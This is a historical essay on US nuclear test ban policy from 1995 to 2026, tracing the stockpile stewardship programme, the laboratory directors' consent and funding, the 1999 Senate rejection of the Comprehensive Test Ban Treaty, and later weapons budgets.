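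The laser survived partly because some of its critics did not oppose it strongly. Von Hippel served on a panel that reviewed whether the laser might help spread nuclear weapons. He told a reporter for AIP's *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* (1997) that some members had concerns but took no strong stand because they feared that opposing the laser might hurt the chances of a complete test ban.

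### How small a test was worth keeping

By 1995 the government had a programme to replace testing but had not decided what counted as a test. The question became urgent in May, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, made the treaty permanent. They also agreed to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996.

That spring the laboratory directors met military commanders and Energy Department leaders in Omaha, at the headquarters of Strategic Command, which controls the country's long-range nuclear forces. According to Hecker, the directors said that tests of up to a kiloton would provide most of what they needed to keep existing weapons safe and reliable, and that the benefits shrank as the limit was lowered. Most of those present favoured a limit of a few hundred tons. Hecker also argued for hydronuclear experiments, now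 with a yield limit of about four pounds, because they had proved useful during the 1958–1961 pause. Livermore thought them less important.

In June the press learned that Pentagon officials wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. O'Leary, the State Department and the arms control agency all opposed this, and nearly two dozen Democratic senators wrote to object. The White House cancelled a meeting where the most senior officials were due to settle the matter, and Lake sent the question back for more study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Plan to Get Further Review* (1995).

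Some of that study came from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed each type of weapon the country planned to keep and concluded that the country could have high confidence in all of them, based on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of which involved modern types.

The argument over 500-ton tests concerned boosting. As a warhead's primary begins to explode, a little hydrogen gas in its hollow core fuses and releases neutrons, which greatly increase the explosion's power. A test of about 500 tons is just large enough to show that boosting has begun. Drell and colleagues accepted that such a test could give some confidence in a rebuilt primary. But as parts aged and factories changed, the laboratories would have to keep testing indefinitely, and the treaty would no longer be a comprehensive ban.

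| Nuclear yield | What a test could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds | Whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | The chain reaction before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | The start of boosting | Useful only if repeated indefinitely |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault works | Leave the treaty and test if this ever becomes necessary |

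The Pentagon's proposed limit was therefore too high for a true ban and too low to deal with the worst problems. The panel also found a cheaper way to guard against ageing. Each primary produces somewhat more energy than it needs to ignite the secondary, and technicians could widen this margin by adding more gas or replacing the gas more often.

The panel's condition, which suited the laboratories, was that the country give "continuing and steady support" to a broad programme of research, inspection and rebuilding, whether or not the treaty allowed small tests. The panel also assumed that the country would develop no new weapon designs.

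Opponents of the ban distrusted the study. According to the Congressional Record, Exon moved to strike authorisation for hydronuclear experiments from a defence bill before the Senate that year, and one senator in the debate called the JASON study "a political report, not a technical report". But the panel included experienced weapon designers, and Drell had told O'Leary two years earlier that the laboratories should have their tests.

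### General Shalikashvili's question

General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had to decide what to recommend, so in the summer of 1995 he called in Hecker, Narath and Bruce Tarter, the new director of Livermore. By Hecker's account, Shalikashvili asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say they did, but that he also could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests.

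Hecker believes that if the directors had answered yes, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing, because he could hardly have overruled them. Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel had given Carter a much firmer warning in 1978, but Hecker was asked only about the existing weapons, and a programme to replace testing was already under way.

The discussion then turned to what would happen if a later director lost confidence in a weapon. Hecker thought it would take great courage for a director to go to a president unprompted and say that the country must either test a weapon or retire it. He credits Shalikashvili with the solution of asking the directors every year.

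In the first week of August, Reis and Charles Curtis, O'Leary's deputy, called Hecker. They told him that Clinton had decided on zero yield, ruling out even the four-pound experiments, and asked whether he would support the decision. Hecker agreed, provided that the policy included a set of safeguards. He also asked them not to present him as an advocate of the treaty. He regarded the ban as a handicap that his laboratory would accept and work with because the president thought it worthwhile.

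### Six safeguards and three laboratories

Clinton (1995) announced the decision on 11 August in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*. In his written statement, he said that O'Leary and the directors had assured him that "we can meet the challenge" of maintaining the deterrent without tests. He listed the safeguards but left out Hecker's reservations. The list closely followed the one the Senate adopted in 1990 with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

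| | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Effective and continuing" underground tests | Stockpile stewardship, with "effective and continuing" experiments |
| B | Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | The same |
| C | Basic capability to resume atmospheric tests | Basic capability to resume nuclear testing |
| D | Better detection of nuclear explosions | The same |
| E | Intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | The same |
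| F | – | Readiness to leave the treaty if a vital weapon fails certification |

Clinton kept some of the wording of Safeguard A but replaced the nuclear tests with experiments.

Safeguard F depended on the new annual certification. Each year the secretaries of defense and energy, advised by the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, would decide whether they still had high confidence in each type of weapon. If they lost confidence in a type they considered critical, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test. Hecker expected this provision to be extremely difficult to use. Even so, certification gave the directors a regular, official chance to ask for tests, which none of their predecessors had had.

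American officials took "zero yield" to rule out any self-sustaining chain reaction, which allowed subcritical experiments but not hydronuclear ones. The limit was not literally zero, since plutonium gives off neutrons on its own and a successful shot at the National Ignition Facility would release some fusion energy.

Clinton made a further promise six weeks later. A panel of outside experts under Robert Galvin had urged the Energy Department to consider merging its weapons laboratories, and had rejected the argument that the country needed a second design laboratory to check the first one's work. In *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, Clinton (1995) announced on 25 September that "the continued vitality of all three" laboratories would be essential. He linked this directly to the zero-yield decision and said that it would require stable funding.

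O'Leary told reporters that the Pentagon had not been comfortable without "an independent review function apart from Los Alamos", according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995). The government's review cited a University of California advisory panel that had recommended keeping three laboratories for about ten years. The university ran both design laboratories, so its panel had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon had no obvious stake in Livermore's survival, and a second opinion matters more when tests cannot settle disagreements.

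The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and Clinton signed it two weeks later.

### What the laboratories had cost before

Spending on nuclear weapons had been falling before stewardship began. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999), by Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida, three critics of the programme, puts the low point at $3.2 billion in fiscal 1995. This is hard to reconcile with the $3.6 billion minimum that von Hippel saw Bell enforcing in late 1993, when officials were preparing the 1995 budget. The minimum may have covered more activities or taken effect later, or von Hippel may have misremembered the figure. By 1997 the budget had risen to $3.9 billion, and Mosher expected the government to spend $61 billion from 1997 to 2010.

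Both sides compared these sums with the Cold War average and drew opposite conclusions.

| | Cold War average | What it counts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosher | $3.7 billion a year in 1996 dollars | Weapons research, testing and production since 1948, but not the making of plutonium, enriched uranium or tritium | Planned spending is 13 per cent lower |
| Mello and colleagues | About $4 billion a year in 1999 dollars | "Roughly comparable activities", plus waste management | $4.5 billion a year is a substantial increase |
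| Energy Department, as reported by AIP | Not given | Nuclear arms production | $4 billion a year is somewhat lower |

The first two averages are nearly equal in the same year's dollars. The disagreement comes mostly from the budgets they are compared with. Mosher used the plan as it stood in 1997, removed the cost of making tritium and allowed for inflation up to 2010. Mello and colleagues used the fiscal 2000 request of $4.53 billion, which was well above what Mosher had expected for that year. Their average also includes waste management, which the new budget did not, so a like-for-like comparison would show a larger increase.

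The laboratories and factories were to receive roughly as much per year as they had averaged during the Cold War, when they built about 70,000 warheads and carried out more than 1,000 tests. They would now build no new types of warhead and conduct no nuclear tests, and the active stockpile had shrunk by half since 1990. Supporters of the programme defended this funding by arguing that safety and environmental rules had made every dollar buy less.

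According to Mosher's figures, new facilities would take less than a tenth of the stewardship budget up to 2010, and most of the rest would pay to run the three laboratories. The number of warheads had little effect on the cost, since cutting the stockpile from 3,500 strategic warheads to 1,000 would save only $90 million a year on new components. The government was mainly paying to keep the laboratories and their staff, as Narath had apparently asked it to do.

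### Payoff or technical need

Mello and colleagues called the programme a "political payoff" for the laboratories' acquiescence. They say officials secured that acquiescence behind closed doors by promising the laboratories and factories $4.5 billion a year for ten years. They cite no document, but von Hippel's recollections of Narath and Bell broadly support the claim, although with a smaller figure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also described the programme as an expensive payoff, according to AIP. Von Hippel told AIP's reporter that the programme was less about preserving the stockpile than about "preserving the weapons-designer community".

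Their technical argument was that the existing weapons worked and that the government only needed to inspect them and replace worn parts. They wrote that replacing a cracked component would give more confidence than any computer analysis of it. Mosher partly supports this view. The laboratories had rarely used nuclear tests to find out whether a defect mattered, and had conducted the great majority to develop new designs or check that newly made weapons worked. A programme that reproduced everything testing had done would therefore include much that the stockpile did not need.

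Reis and colleagues give the best argument against simply replacing parts. The factory that made plutonium cores, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, had closed, so in 1993 the government could not easily make new ones. Nobody knew how long the old cores would last, because people had been making plutonium metal for barely 50 years. The government had to study ageing or rebuild a factory, and it needed to know how urgent rebuilding was. Reis was defending his own programme, but the JASON panel independently supported his central point. It warned that replacement parts made by new processes might eventually reduce confidence in the weapons, much as Batzel had argued in 1977.

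The charge is more convincing for the laser. Many experts thought secondaries were stable and well understood. Even Kidder, a pioneer of laser fusion who thought the machine would be useful, expected it to help the weapons programme only indirectly, by offering physicists challenging work in a related field. Mello and colleagues quote an unnamed Senate aide who agreed that the laser's budget should be zero but said his senator was "not going to get in the way" of the treaty.

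Estimates of how much the government could have saved differ widely. Mello and colleagues thought it could cut $2.6 billion a year, more than half the budget. Mosher costed a "minimal" programme that would cancel the laser and most other new facilities, combine much of the design work at one laboratory and replace more parts. It would save $3.3 billion through 2010, or about $250 million a year. Much of the gap comes from the number of people each plan would keep. If the payoff is defined narrowly as spending on facilities and duplication that the stockpile could do without, it was perhaps a twentieth of the budget on Mosher's figures.

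Officials were open about wanting to keep the scientists. The Energy Department listed attracting new talent among the programme's main goals and used that goal to justify the laser. Hecker preferred a strong research programme with no tests to an occasional test without one. He feared that a laboratory that relied on a few tests a year would end up doing routine repairs and lose the people who could solve an unexpected problem. He saw the money for scientists as the technical safeguard. A laboratory director would also want that money for his institution, and the two motives are impossible to separate.

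### Whether the money bought consent

In 1993 the laboratories had little bargaining power. The law already set an end date for testing, both houses of Congress had large Democratic majorities, and the president had campaigned for a ban. The directors could have appealed over O'Leary's head, but von Hippel thought they would have struggled to win. Hecker says he had understood in 1992 that testing was over. Narath's offer looks like the best deal the laboratories could get when they were about to lose. The money made the decision easier for them to accept, but Clinton could probably have stopped the tests without it.

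Two years later the directors were in a stronger position. Republicans had won control of Congress, the Pentagon wanted to keep small tests, and Clinton now needed a treaty that the Senate might accept. He said in September 1995 that he had been "able to make that decision based on assurances" from O'Leary and the directors. If Hecker is right about Shalikashvili, the country's senior officer would have supported testing had the directors answered differently. Clinton had overruled the Joint Chiefs' chairman in 1993, but overruling the chairman again with all three directors opposed would have put the treaty at much greater risk.

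The directors' consent therefore mattered more in 1995, and funding helped make it possible. Hecker could tell the general that he did not know whether he would need to test partly because he had a programme that might make testing unnecessary. But the budget was still far from secure when he answered, and some of the money came after the directors had consented. Hecker recalls that Reis used Clinton's decision to press for more funding, and took the directors to Congress and the budget office to argue that keeping weapons reliable under a test ban would be expensive.

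In return, Clinton got only the directors' agreement to do their best without tests and to report each year on whether this was working. Hecker never endorsed the treaty, and some people in the military establishment still thought he had sold out instead of resisting, as Agnew had. He and Narath could not commit their successors, and both had left their posts by the time the Senate voted on the treaty in 1999.

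## Why the safeguards did not win the Senate in 1999

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, when it got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 senators against and one voting "present". By then the three laboratories had their stockpile stewardship programme, funded at more than $4 billion a year. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had testified that the Chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package". In 1963 the Chiefs' support and a similar package had helped the Limited Test Ban Treaty pass by 80 votes to 19.

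### What the directors said

In 1997 Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who later organised the opposition to the treaty, sent 21 questions to the directors of the two design laboratories. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) printed their answers. Kyl asked why the laboratories had changed their long-held view that testing was essential. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos replied that they had not. He said testing was still technically the best way to keep the weapons safe and reliable, but once the president had decided to stop, the laboratory had a duty to do its best without tests. "We support the nation's policy decisions; we don't make them", he wrote. Bruce Tarter of Livermore also said that his laboratory's view had not fundamentally changed, although its job had shifted from designing new weapons to looking after old ones.

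Hecker and Tarter had both certified their weapons that year, but Hecker admitted that confidence had fallen somewhat since 1992. His laboratory had several times found problems that it would once have settled with a nuclear test. One or two tests a year, mostly of about ten kilotons, would have helped check the new methods. He also said the programme had improved morale. In 1995 some of his best people had left weapons work or were preparing to, but two years later "the spirit and the excitement" were back. Tarter worried most that the government would not keep up its support.

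Neither director told Kyl how the Senate should vote. But Thad Cochran of Mississippi, who chaired the hearing, said his staff had met senior officials from the laboratories and the Energy Department, and that nearly all of them would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until the programme was more mature. Cochran named nobody and was sceptical of the treaty himself, but that preference would be understandable in people who had to make an untried programme work.

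The White House gave a simpler version. When Clinton visited Los Alamos in February 1998, Tarter, Paul Robinson of Sandia and John Browne, Hecker's successor, said that stewardship "will enable us to maintain America's nuclear deterrent without nuclear testing". The White House Working Group on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's *Lab Directors affirm* (1998), a publicity sheet, printed this sentence beneath a headline about the deterrent being secure under the treaty. The directors' sentence did not mention the treaty, but Clinton linked the two in his speech, citing their assurance and then saying that the treaty was good for American security.

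In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, Robinson (1999) objected to this way of presenting his views. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October that any account of his support that left out its conditions was "incomplete and misleading". He recalled that in August 1995 the White House had asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" Officials then offered one provision after another, which became the six safeguards. This is stronger evidence of a bargain than von Hippel's recollection of 1993, because Robinson took part in the talks and described them only four years later. But he described a list of commitments, not a sum of money.

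He most valued Safeguard F, the promise to leave the treaty and test if a vital weapon failed certification. The White House agreed to it "somewhat to our dismay", he said, so the directors may have asked for it expecting a refusal.

| | On keeping weapons reliable without tests | On the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hecker, September 1997 | "Reasonable confidence", no guarantee | A matter for policy makers |
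| Tarter, September 1997 | Confident if the programme goes to plan | No recommendation |
| All three, February 1998 | "We are confident" | No recommendation |
| Robinson, 7 October 1999 | "May be possible", at higher risk than ever before | The Senate's decision, but advises against limits that others could evade |
| Tarter, 7 October 1999 | "Excellent chance", but "not a sure thing" | No recommendation |
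| All three, 8 October 1999 | Confident if the programme is "fully supported and sustained" | Point to the right to withdraw |

Robinson came closest to opposing the treaty. He told the senators that the policy was theirs to judge, but that nobody could verify a limit of zero yield. If other countries tested just below the level that monitors could detect, he said, the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage". He advised against accepting limits that allowed this, and by his own account the treaty allowed it. He would have preferred to let every country test up to the limit of detection. Yet he saw no grave difficulties for Sandia's own work under a permanent ban, as long as the laboratory had enough money for staff and test equipment.

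Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, stayed close to what he had written two years earlier. In February 1999, Browne reported in *Testimony of John C. Browne* that he had again certified the Los Alamos weapons. That October, Browne (1999), in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, reminded senators that nobody could take the weapons' safety and reliability for granted.

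The day after the hearing, the three directors clarified their testimony in a joint letter, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, an analysis by the treaty advocate Daryl Kimball. They said there could never be a guarantee, but that they were confident in a fully supported programme. Their doubts do not show that they had lost confidence since Clinton's visit, because Hecker and Tarter had already expressed most of them in 1997. The joint sentence of 1998 had left those doubts out.

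### An amendment that nobody opposed

The Democrats tried to strengthen the safeguards during the debate. Joseph Biden of Delaware presented an amendment on behalf of Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, that would have written all six into the Senate's resolution of ratification. According to Medalia, Biden explained that conditions in the resolution would bind all later presidents, which the promises of 1995 could not do because they were only statements of policy.

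The amendment also made Safeguard F firmer. Clinton had said only that he "would be prepared" to withdraw from the treaty, while the amendment required a president who decided that testing was necessary to consult the Senate and withdraw. But a reluctant president could still decide that testing was unnecessary. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who was assistant to Livermore's director, had urged senators in 1997 to ask whether such a complicated process would ever lead to a test.

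Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and wanted to defeat the treaty, said of the safeguards amendment, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards". The Senate adopted it by unanimous consent, then rejected the treaty, and the amendment lapsed.

Opponents could easily agree to the amendment because they gave up nothing by doing so. Most of them wanted strong laboratories and good intelligence whether or not the treaty passed, and Congress was already paying for both. The country had also stopped testing seven years earlier, under a moratorium that the vote would not end. Senators who wanted the safeguards therefore didn't need to accept the treaty to get them. Kennedy's letter had given Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in 1963, a reason to win over colleagues, but Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican leader in 1999, could support every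 safeguard and still vote against the treaty.

### The case against the treaty

The opponents' main technical objection was that stewardship was unproven. James Schlesinger, who had helped weaken Carter's test ban while he was energy secretary, told the 1997 hearing that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline over the decades. He said stewardship might slow the decline, but the new machines would not be fully available for a decade, and scientists would need more years to assess the results. He added that officials had asked the laboratories only how to keep confidence without tests, not how to keep it as high as possible. Robinson conceded this in 1999, saying that the directors' description of stewardship as the best method available without testing was "in some sense a tautology", because their instructions ruled out any other case.

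Barker added that the original plan had been more cautious. Under the readiness programme that Congress ordered in the 1980s, the laboratories were to check their new tools against continuing nuclear tests before any ban began. The moratorium had made that impossible. Tarter's partial answer was to see whether the new computer programs could correctly predict the results of past tests, including the failures. This does check the programs, but it cannot show how a weapon behaves when it is older than any that was tested.

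Lott and Kyl also cited Livermore's 1987 report to Congress that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kimball replied with a 1996 study by all three laboratories. They had found about 830 defects in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, fewer than one per cent of them through nuclear tests. Both figures can be right, since inspectors find most faults by taking weapons apart, while a test can show whether a repair works. Kimball's figure therefore weakens the claim that the country needed tests to discover faults, but it does not settle whether it would need them to confirm repairs.

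The second objection was about money, and the directors supplied the opponents' best material. Robinson called the country's record of supporting safeguards "dismal". He said that none of the officials who had negotiated the 1995 safeguards with the directors was still in office, and that budget officials now answered requests with "everyone needs more money". He claimed that the budget for readiness had fallen by about half each year after the 1963 treaty took effect. So steep a fall is doubtful, because the readiness programme was busy in its early years, but he was right that the government eventually let it wither.

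Tarter said that stewardship had received less than requested every year. But Harry Reid of Nevada had noted, in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), that Congress gave the programme about $200 million more for 1998 than the administration had requested. Tarter may have meant the laboratories' requests. Reid also reported that the department had since concluded it needed about $500 million a year more than the administration had requested.

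Robinson asked for a commitment to maintain the factories that make weapon parts. He also asked for a regular review of all six safeguards, because only the sixth had one. Biden's amendment added neither. It also could not oblige later Congresses to provide the money, which was the main thing the directors feared losing.

The third objection was that other countries could cheat. The treaty's negotiators had informally aimed for a monitoring network that could detect explosions of about one kiloton that the tester made no effort to hide. Inspecting a suspect's territory would require 30 votes on the treaty's 51-member executive council, and Robinson doubted that any guilty country would let inspectors catch it. Kimball answered that American intelligence and civilian seismic stations could detect much smaller explosions, and that tests below a few hundred tons could not show whether a two-stage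 weapon would work. His reply is persuasive about major new weapons, but a zero-yield limit still could not be verified, and the safeguards on monitoring could only narrow the gap between what the treaty banned and what could be detected.

### Forty-four votes before the hearing

The Senate's timetable limited how much these arguments could matter. For two years Helms had refused to hold hearings on the treaty until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements. In the spring of 1999 Kyl and Paul Coverdell of Georgia began quietly asking fellow Republicans how they would vote. *The Right Thing for Our Country*, journalist Matthew Rees's inside account in the Washington Examiner, reports that they found as many as 30 opponents within about a month. By September they had 34, enough to block the treaty, but Lott and Helms wanted at least 40 in case some gave way under White House pressure. By the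 end of the month they had 44.

The Democrats did not know this. All 45 of them had signed a letter in July demanding action on the treaty, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's business until it scheduled a debate. On 29 September Biden told Helms that he would propose a resolution calling for hearings and a vote. Lott instead offered a vote within days. The Democrats negotiated for a little more time and accepted on 1 October, partly because they expected the treaty would otherwise wait until 2001 or later.

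The directors testified six days after that agreement, when Kyl already had ten more votes than he needed. Their testimony therefore cannot have decided the outcome, though it may have affected the size of the defeat. Richard Lugar of Indiana, usually Clinton's most reliable Republican ally on foreign policy, announced on the day of the hearing that he would vote no, and other moderates soon followed. But even a full endorsement from all three directors would have needed to win over 19 more senators in under a week for the treaty to pass.

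Former members of the weapons establishment probably had more influence than the serving directors. Kyl and Coverdell brought in two retired Livermore officials to brief senators, and Schlesinger spoke at a Republican lunch on 21 September. Lott later said that Schlesinger "had the greatest impact on me". John Foster, the former Livermore director who had testified against the 1963 treaty, opposed this one in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr* (1999). The safeguards offered much to people who had laboratories to run but nothing to retired officials, whom senators still regarded as experts.

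The funding may even have encouraged the serving directors to voice their doubts. Kimball argues that the laboratories stressed the difficulties of stewardship partly to get larger budgets. He offers no documentary proof, and the directors' doubts were probably sincere, since Hecker had expressed similar ones in 1995. Still, directors who needed money every year had little reason to say that those difficulties were solved, and Tarter used his testimony to ask for faster progress and a public commitment of resources.

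Party mattered more than the laboratories' interests. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, represented Los Alamos and Sandia and chaired the subcommittee that wrote their budget. Reid was a Democrat whose state contained the test site. Both had supported stewardship, but Domenici voted against the treaty and Reid voted for it. Fifty-one of the 55 Republicans voted no, and no Democrat did. In the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, the arms control lobbyist John Isaacs called the fight purely partisan. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, mocked the search for hidden motives and said the Senate had simply rejected a bad treaty.

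The same Republican leadership had let Clinton's chemical weapons treaty pass in 1997, so partisanship alone cannot explain the test ban's defeat. In 1999, however, Kyl had months to persuade his colleagues before the White House began a serious campaign. His arguments about testing and verification gave them good reasons for a vote that also suited their party.

The short debate removed the chance of a compromise. Lugar himself complained that the Senate had squeezed many months of work into a few days. Senators and officials had negotiated over the safeguards in 1963, but nobody did so in 1999. On 12 October, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, asked to postpone the vote, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent and a few conservatives refused. Kyl had circulated a legal argument that a delay would leave the ban partly in force, because a country that signs a treaty must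 respect its purpose even before ratifying it. More time would probably have spared the treaty a formal defeat, but it is much less likely to have produced the 67 votes needed, since many of the Republicans who wanted a delay also opposed the treaty.

### Shalikashvili's repairs

In 2000 Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to find out what might win over the sceptics. In *Why the Senate Rejected the CTBT and the Implications of its Demise*, Kyl (2000) took the appointment as evidence that Clinton had "not given up on his dream". Shalikashvili's report, delivered in January 2001, made recommendations on the spread of nuclear weapons, monitoring, stewardship and the treaty's unlimited duration. None of them required other countries to renegotiate the text.

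For stewardship, Shalikashvili wanted the government to give priority to inspecting and refurbishing weapons, plan the budget over several years, and decide soon whether it needed a large new factory for plutonium cores. These proposals partly addressed Robinson's complaints about production and unreliable funding. Shalikashvili also proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years after ratification. If a review left serious doubts about the treaty's value, the president would be prepared to withdraw.

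Carter had proposed a three-year ban, with tests expected to resume when it expired. Under Shalikashvili's proposal, the ban would continue unless a review found against it. This would have been easier for other countries to accept, and it gave doubtful senators a fixed date to reconsider the ban. It did little to reassure anyone who shared Robinson's view that zero yield was unverifiable. Clinton left office the month Shalikashvili made his proposal. His successor, George W. Bush, had opposed the treaty as a candidate and never asked the Senate to take it up again.

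## Whether the funding and the pause lasted, 2000–2026

Neither George W. Bush nor any president since has resumed testing, though no American law now requires the pause. The 1992 moratorium law allowed its ban to lapse if another country tested after September 1996, as India and Pakistan did in 1998. The pause has continued as presidential policy, based, according to Congress's audit office, GAO, on a continuing judgement that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. The funding promised to the laboratories in return for accepting a test ban was no more secure, since Congress set the budget each year.

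### More money than the planners asked for

In the 1990s officials expected stewardship to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Medalia counted $68.9 billion for weapons activities in fiscal years 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year. Congress gave the programme an average of 1.9 per cent more than administrations requested.

| Weapons activities, $ billion | Dollars of the time | 2026 dollars, roughly |
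|---|---|---|
| 1995, the low point | 3.2 | 6 |
| 1996–2008, yearly average | 5.3 | 9 |
| 2013, after automatic cuts | 7.0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 2026, regular budget | 20.4 | 20 |
| 2027, requested | 27.4 | 27 |

The conversions use a price index for the whole economy, and consumer prices would make the early figures slightly higher. Converted the same way, Mosher's Cold War average is about $7 billion a year. The regular budget for 2026 is therefore nearly three times the average from when the country was testing and building warheads by the thousand, although Mosher left out the cost of making nuclear materials.

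Most of this growth has little to do with the test ban. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) breaks down the spending of the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that has run the weapons programme since 2000. A separate 2025 law added $3.9 billion, and the agency expected to commit most of it in 2026.

| $ billion | 2026 regular budget | 2025 law | 2027 request |
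|---|---|---|---|
| Research, technology and engineering | 3.3 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Rebuilding production | 5.3 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | 5.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3.3 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Security, transport and other | 2.5 | – | 2.9 |

The research line funds subcritical experiments, studies of ageing plutonium and the yearly assessment of the weapons, so it is the closest measure of what it costs to go without testing. It is about a sixth of the budget. That share slightly overstates the cost, because the line now includes a programme to design and prototype new weapons quickly. About half of the increase requested for 2027 would go to production. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved only $22.1 billion for weapons activities, noting that the agency had not yet committed $2.6 billion it already had.

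The laboratories receive more than the research budget line, because they also design the modernised warheads and Los Alamos makes plutonium cores. In 2008 the three laboratories received $3.3 billion for weapons work, about $5 billion in 2026 dollars. A precise comparison with today is difficult because the NNSA reorganised its budget categories in 2021.

Some of the production money addresses an old complaint. Paul Robinson of Sandia had asked in 1999 for a commitment to maintain the factories, and ten years later a Tennessee plant that makes uranium parts still depended on a steam system from 1954. But that system would have needed replacing even if the United States had kept testing.

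### Why nobody could prove a broken promise

By 2009 the budget had been growing by about 5 per cent a year, roughly twice as fast as prices, yet complaints about neglect were common. Medalia collected many of them. Defense Secretary Robert Gates spoke of a "serious brain drain" of veteran designers. Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, said that tight budgets and the rising cost of regulation put the "fundamental premise of Stockpile Stewardship" at risk. George Miller, who had presented the laboratories' proposed tests to Hazel O'Leary in 1993 and now directed Livermore, said that cuts in computing money were making it harder for the laboratory to improve its weapon simulations. A congressional commission called the funding for the safeguards inadequate.

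Supporters of the test ban could point to the giant laser, the X-ray facility and a series of the world's fastest computers. Some thought the laboratories could ease staff shortages by moving a small part of their construction money into hiring. Both sides may have been right, because total funding can grow while particular programmes are cut.

Medalia thought the dispute could not be settled because the safeguards did not specify how to carry them out, which left no agreed way to measure progress. The 1963 promises were easier to measure progress against because Roswell Gilpatric's letter to the Senate gave a deadline for the first tests.

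Medalia saw several problems with guaranteeing a budget adjusted for inflation. The necessary work changes over time, and an unexpected fault in one warhead would take money from everything else. Above all, he wrote, "Money measures input, not output": spending $100 million on a programme does not show that the country got $100 million of value from it. Medalia suggested other checks, such as yearly public testimony from the directors and their critics, or an independent office to monitor the safeguards. Barry Hannah, a Navy warhead official, proposed that crews lower a mock device down a shaft in Nevada every year, as if for a real test, which would show whether the country could still prepare one.

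### A second purchase in 2010

The next bargain was still about a budget figure. In April 2010 Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty did not restrict tests, but it needed Republican votes in the Senate, and Obama hoped to bring the test ban back there afterwards. In May his administration gave the Senate a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on the weapons laboratories and factories.

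In 2010 Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999, said the Obama administration's spending plan for the nuclear weapons complex was not enough. In November the administration raised the plan to about $85 billion, with more money for a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos and a uranium plant in Tennessee. Kyl still wanted to delay the vote on the New START treaty.

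On 1 December the three laboratory directors wrote to the senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee that they were very pleased with the new plan and that its budgets would let them maintain the weapons at acceptable risk under the treaty's limits. Two of them, Anastasio and Miller, had complained about money the year before. The three directors endorsed the plan rather than the treaty, but no earlier director had tied his approval so openly to a budget.

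The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Thad Cochran, the sceptical chairman of the 1997 hearing on the test ban, voted for it after Obama promised in writing to request the money. Thirteen Republicans supported the treaty, which would have failed if seven supporters had switched sides. The promised money may well have been decisive, which is harder to argue for the safeguards of 1963.

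In August 2011 Congress and Obama agreed to cap government spending. Weapons activities received about $7.2 billion for 2012 instead of the planned $7.6 billion, and about $7.0 billion for 2013 instead of $7.9 billion. The administration postponed the Los Alamos plutonium laboratory and later abandoned it. Republicans accused Obama of breaking the bargain, although Republican votes had helped pass both the caps and the smaller budgets.

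From 2011 to 2020 Congress provided nearly $90 billion, slightly more than planned, because large increases after 2017 made up for the early cuts. But Clinton had promised the laboratories stable funding, and later increases do not help a laboratory keep its staff through two or three lean years. Obama never asked the Senate to vote on the test ban.

### What stewardship has produced

The laboratory directors have told the government every year since the 1990s that the country has no technical need to resume testing. Medalia counted 13 such assessments by 2009. A 2002 law made them compulsory and required the directors to send them to the president and Congress through the energy and defense secretaries. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had "again certified our weapon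 stockpile as reliable" (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2026).

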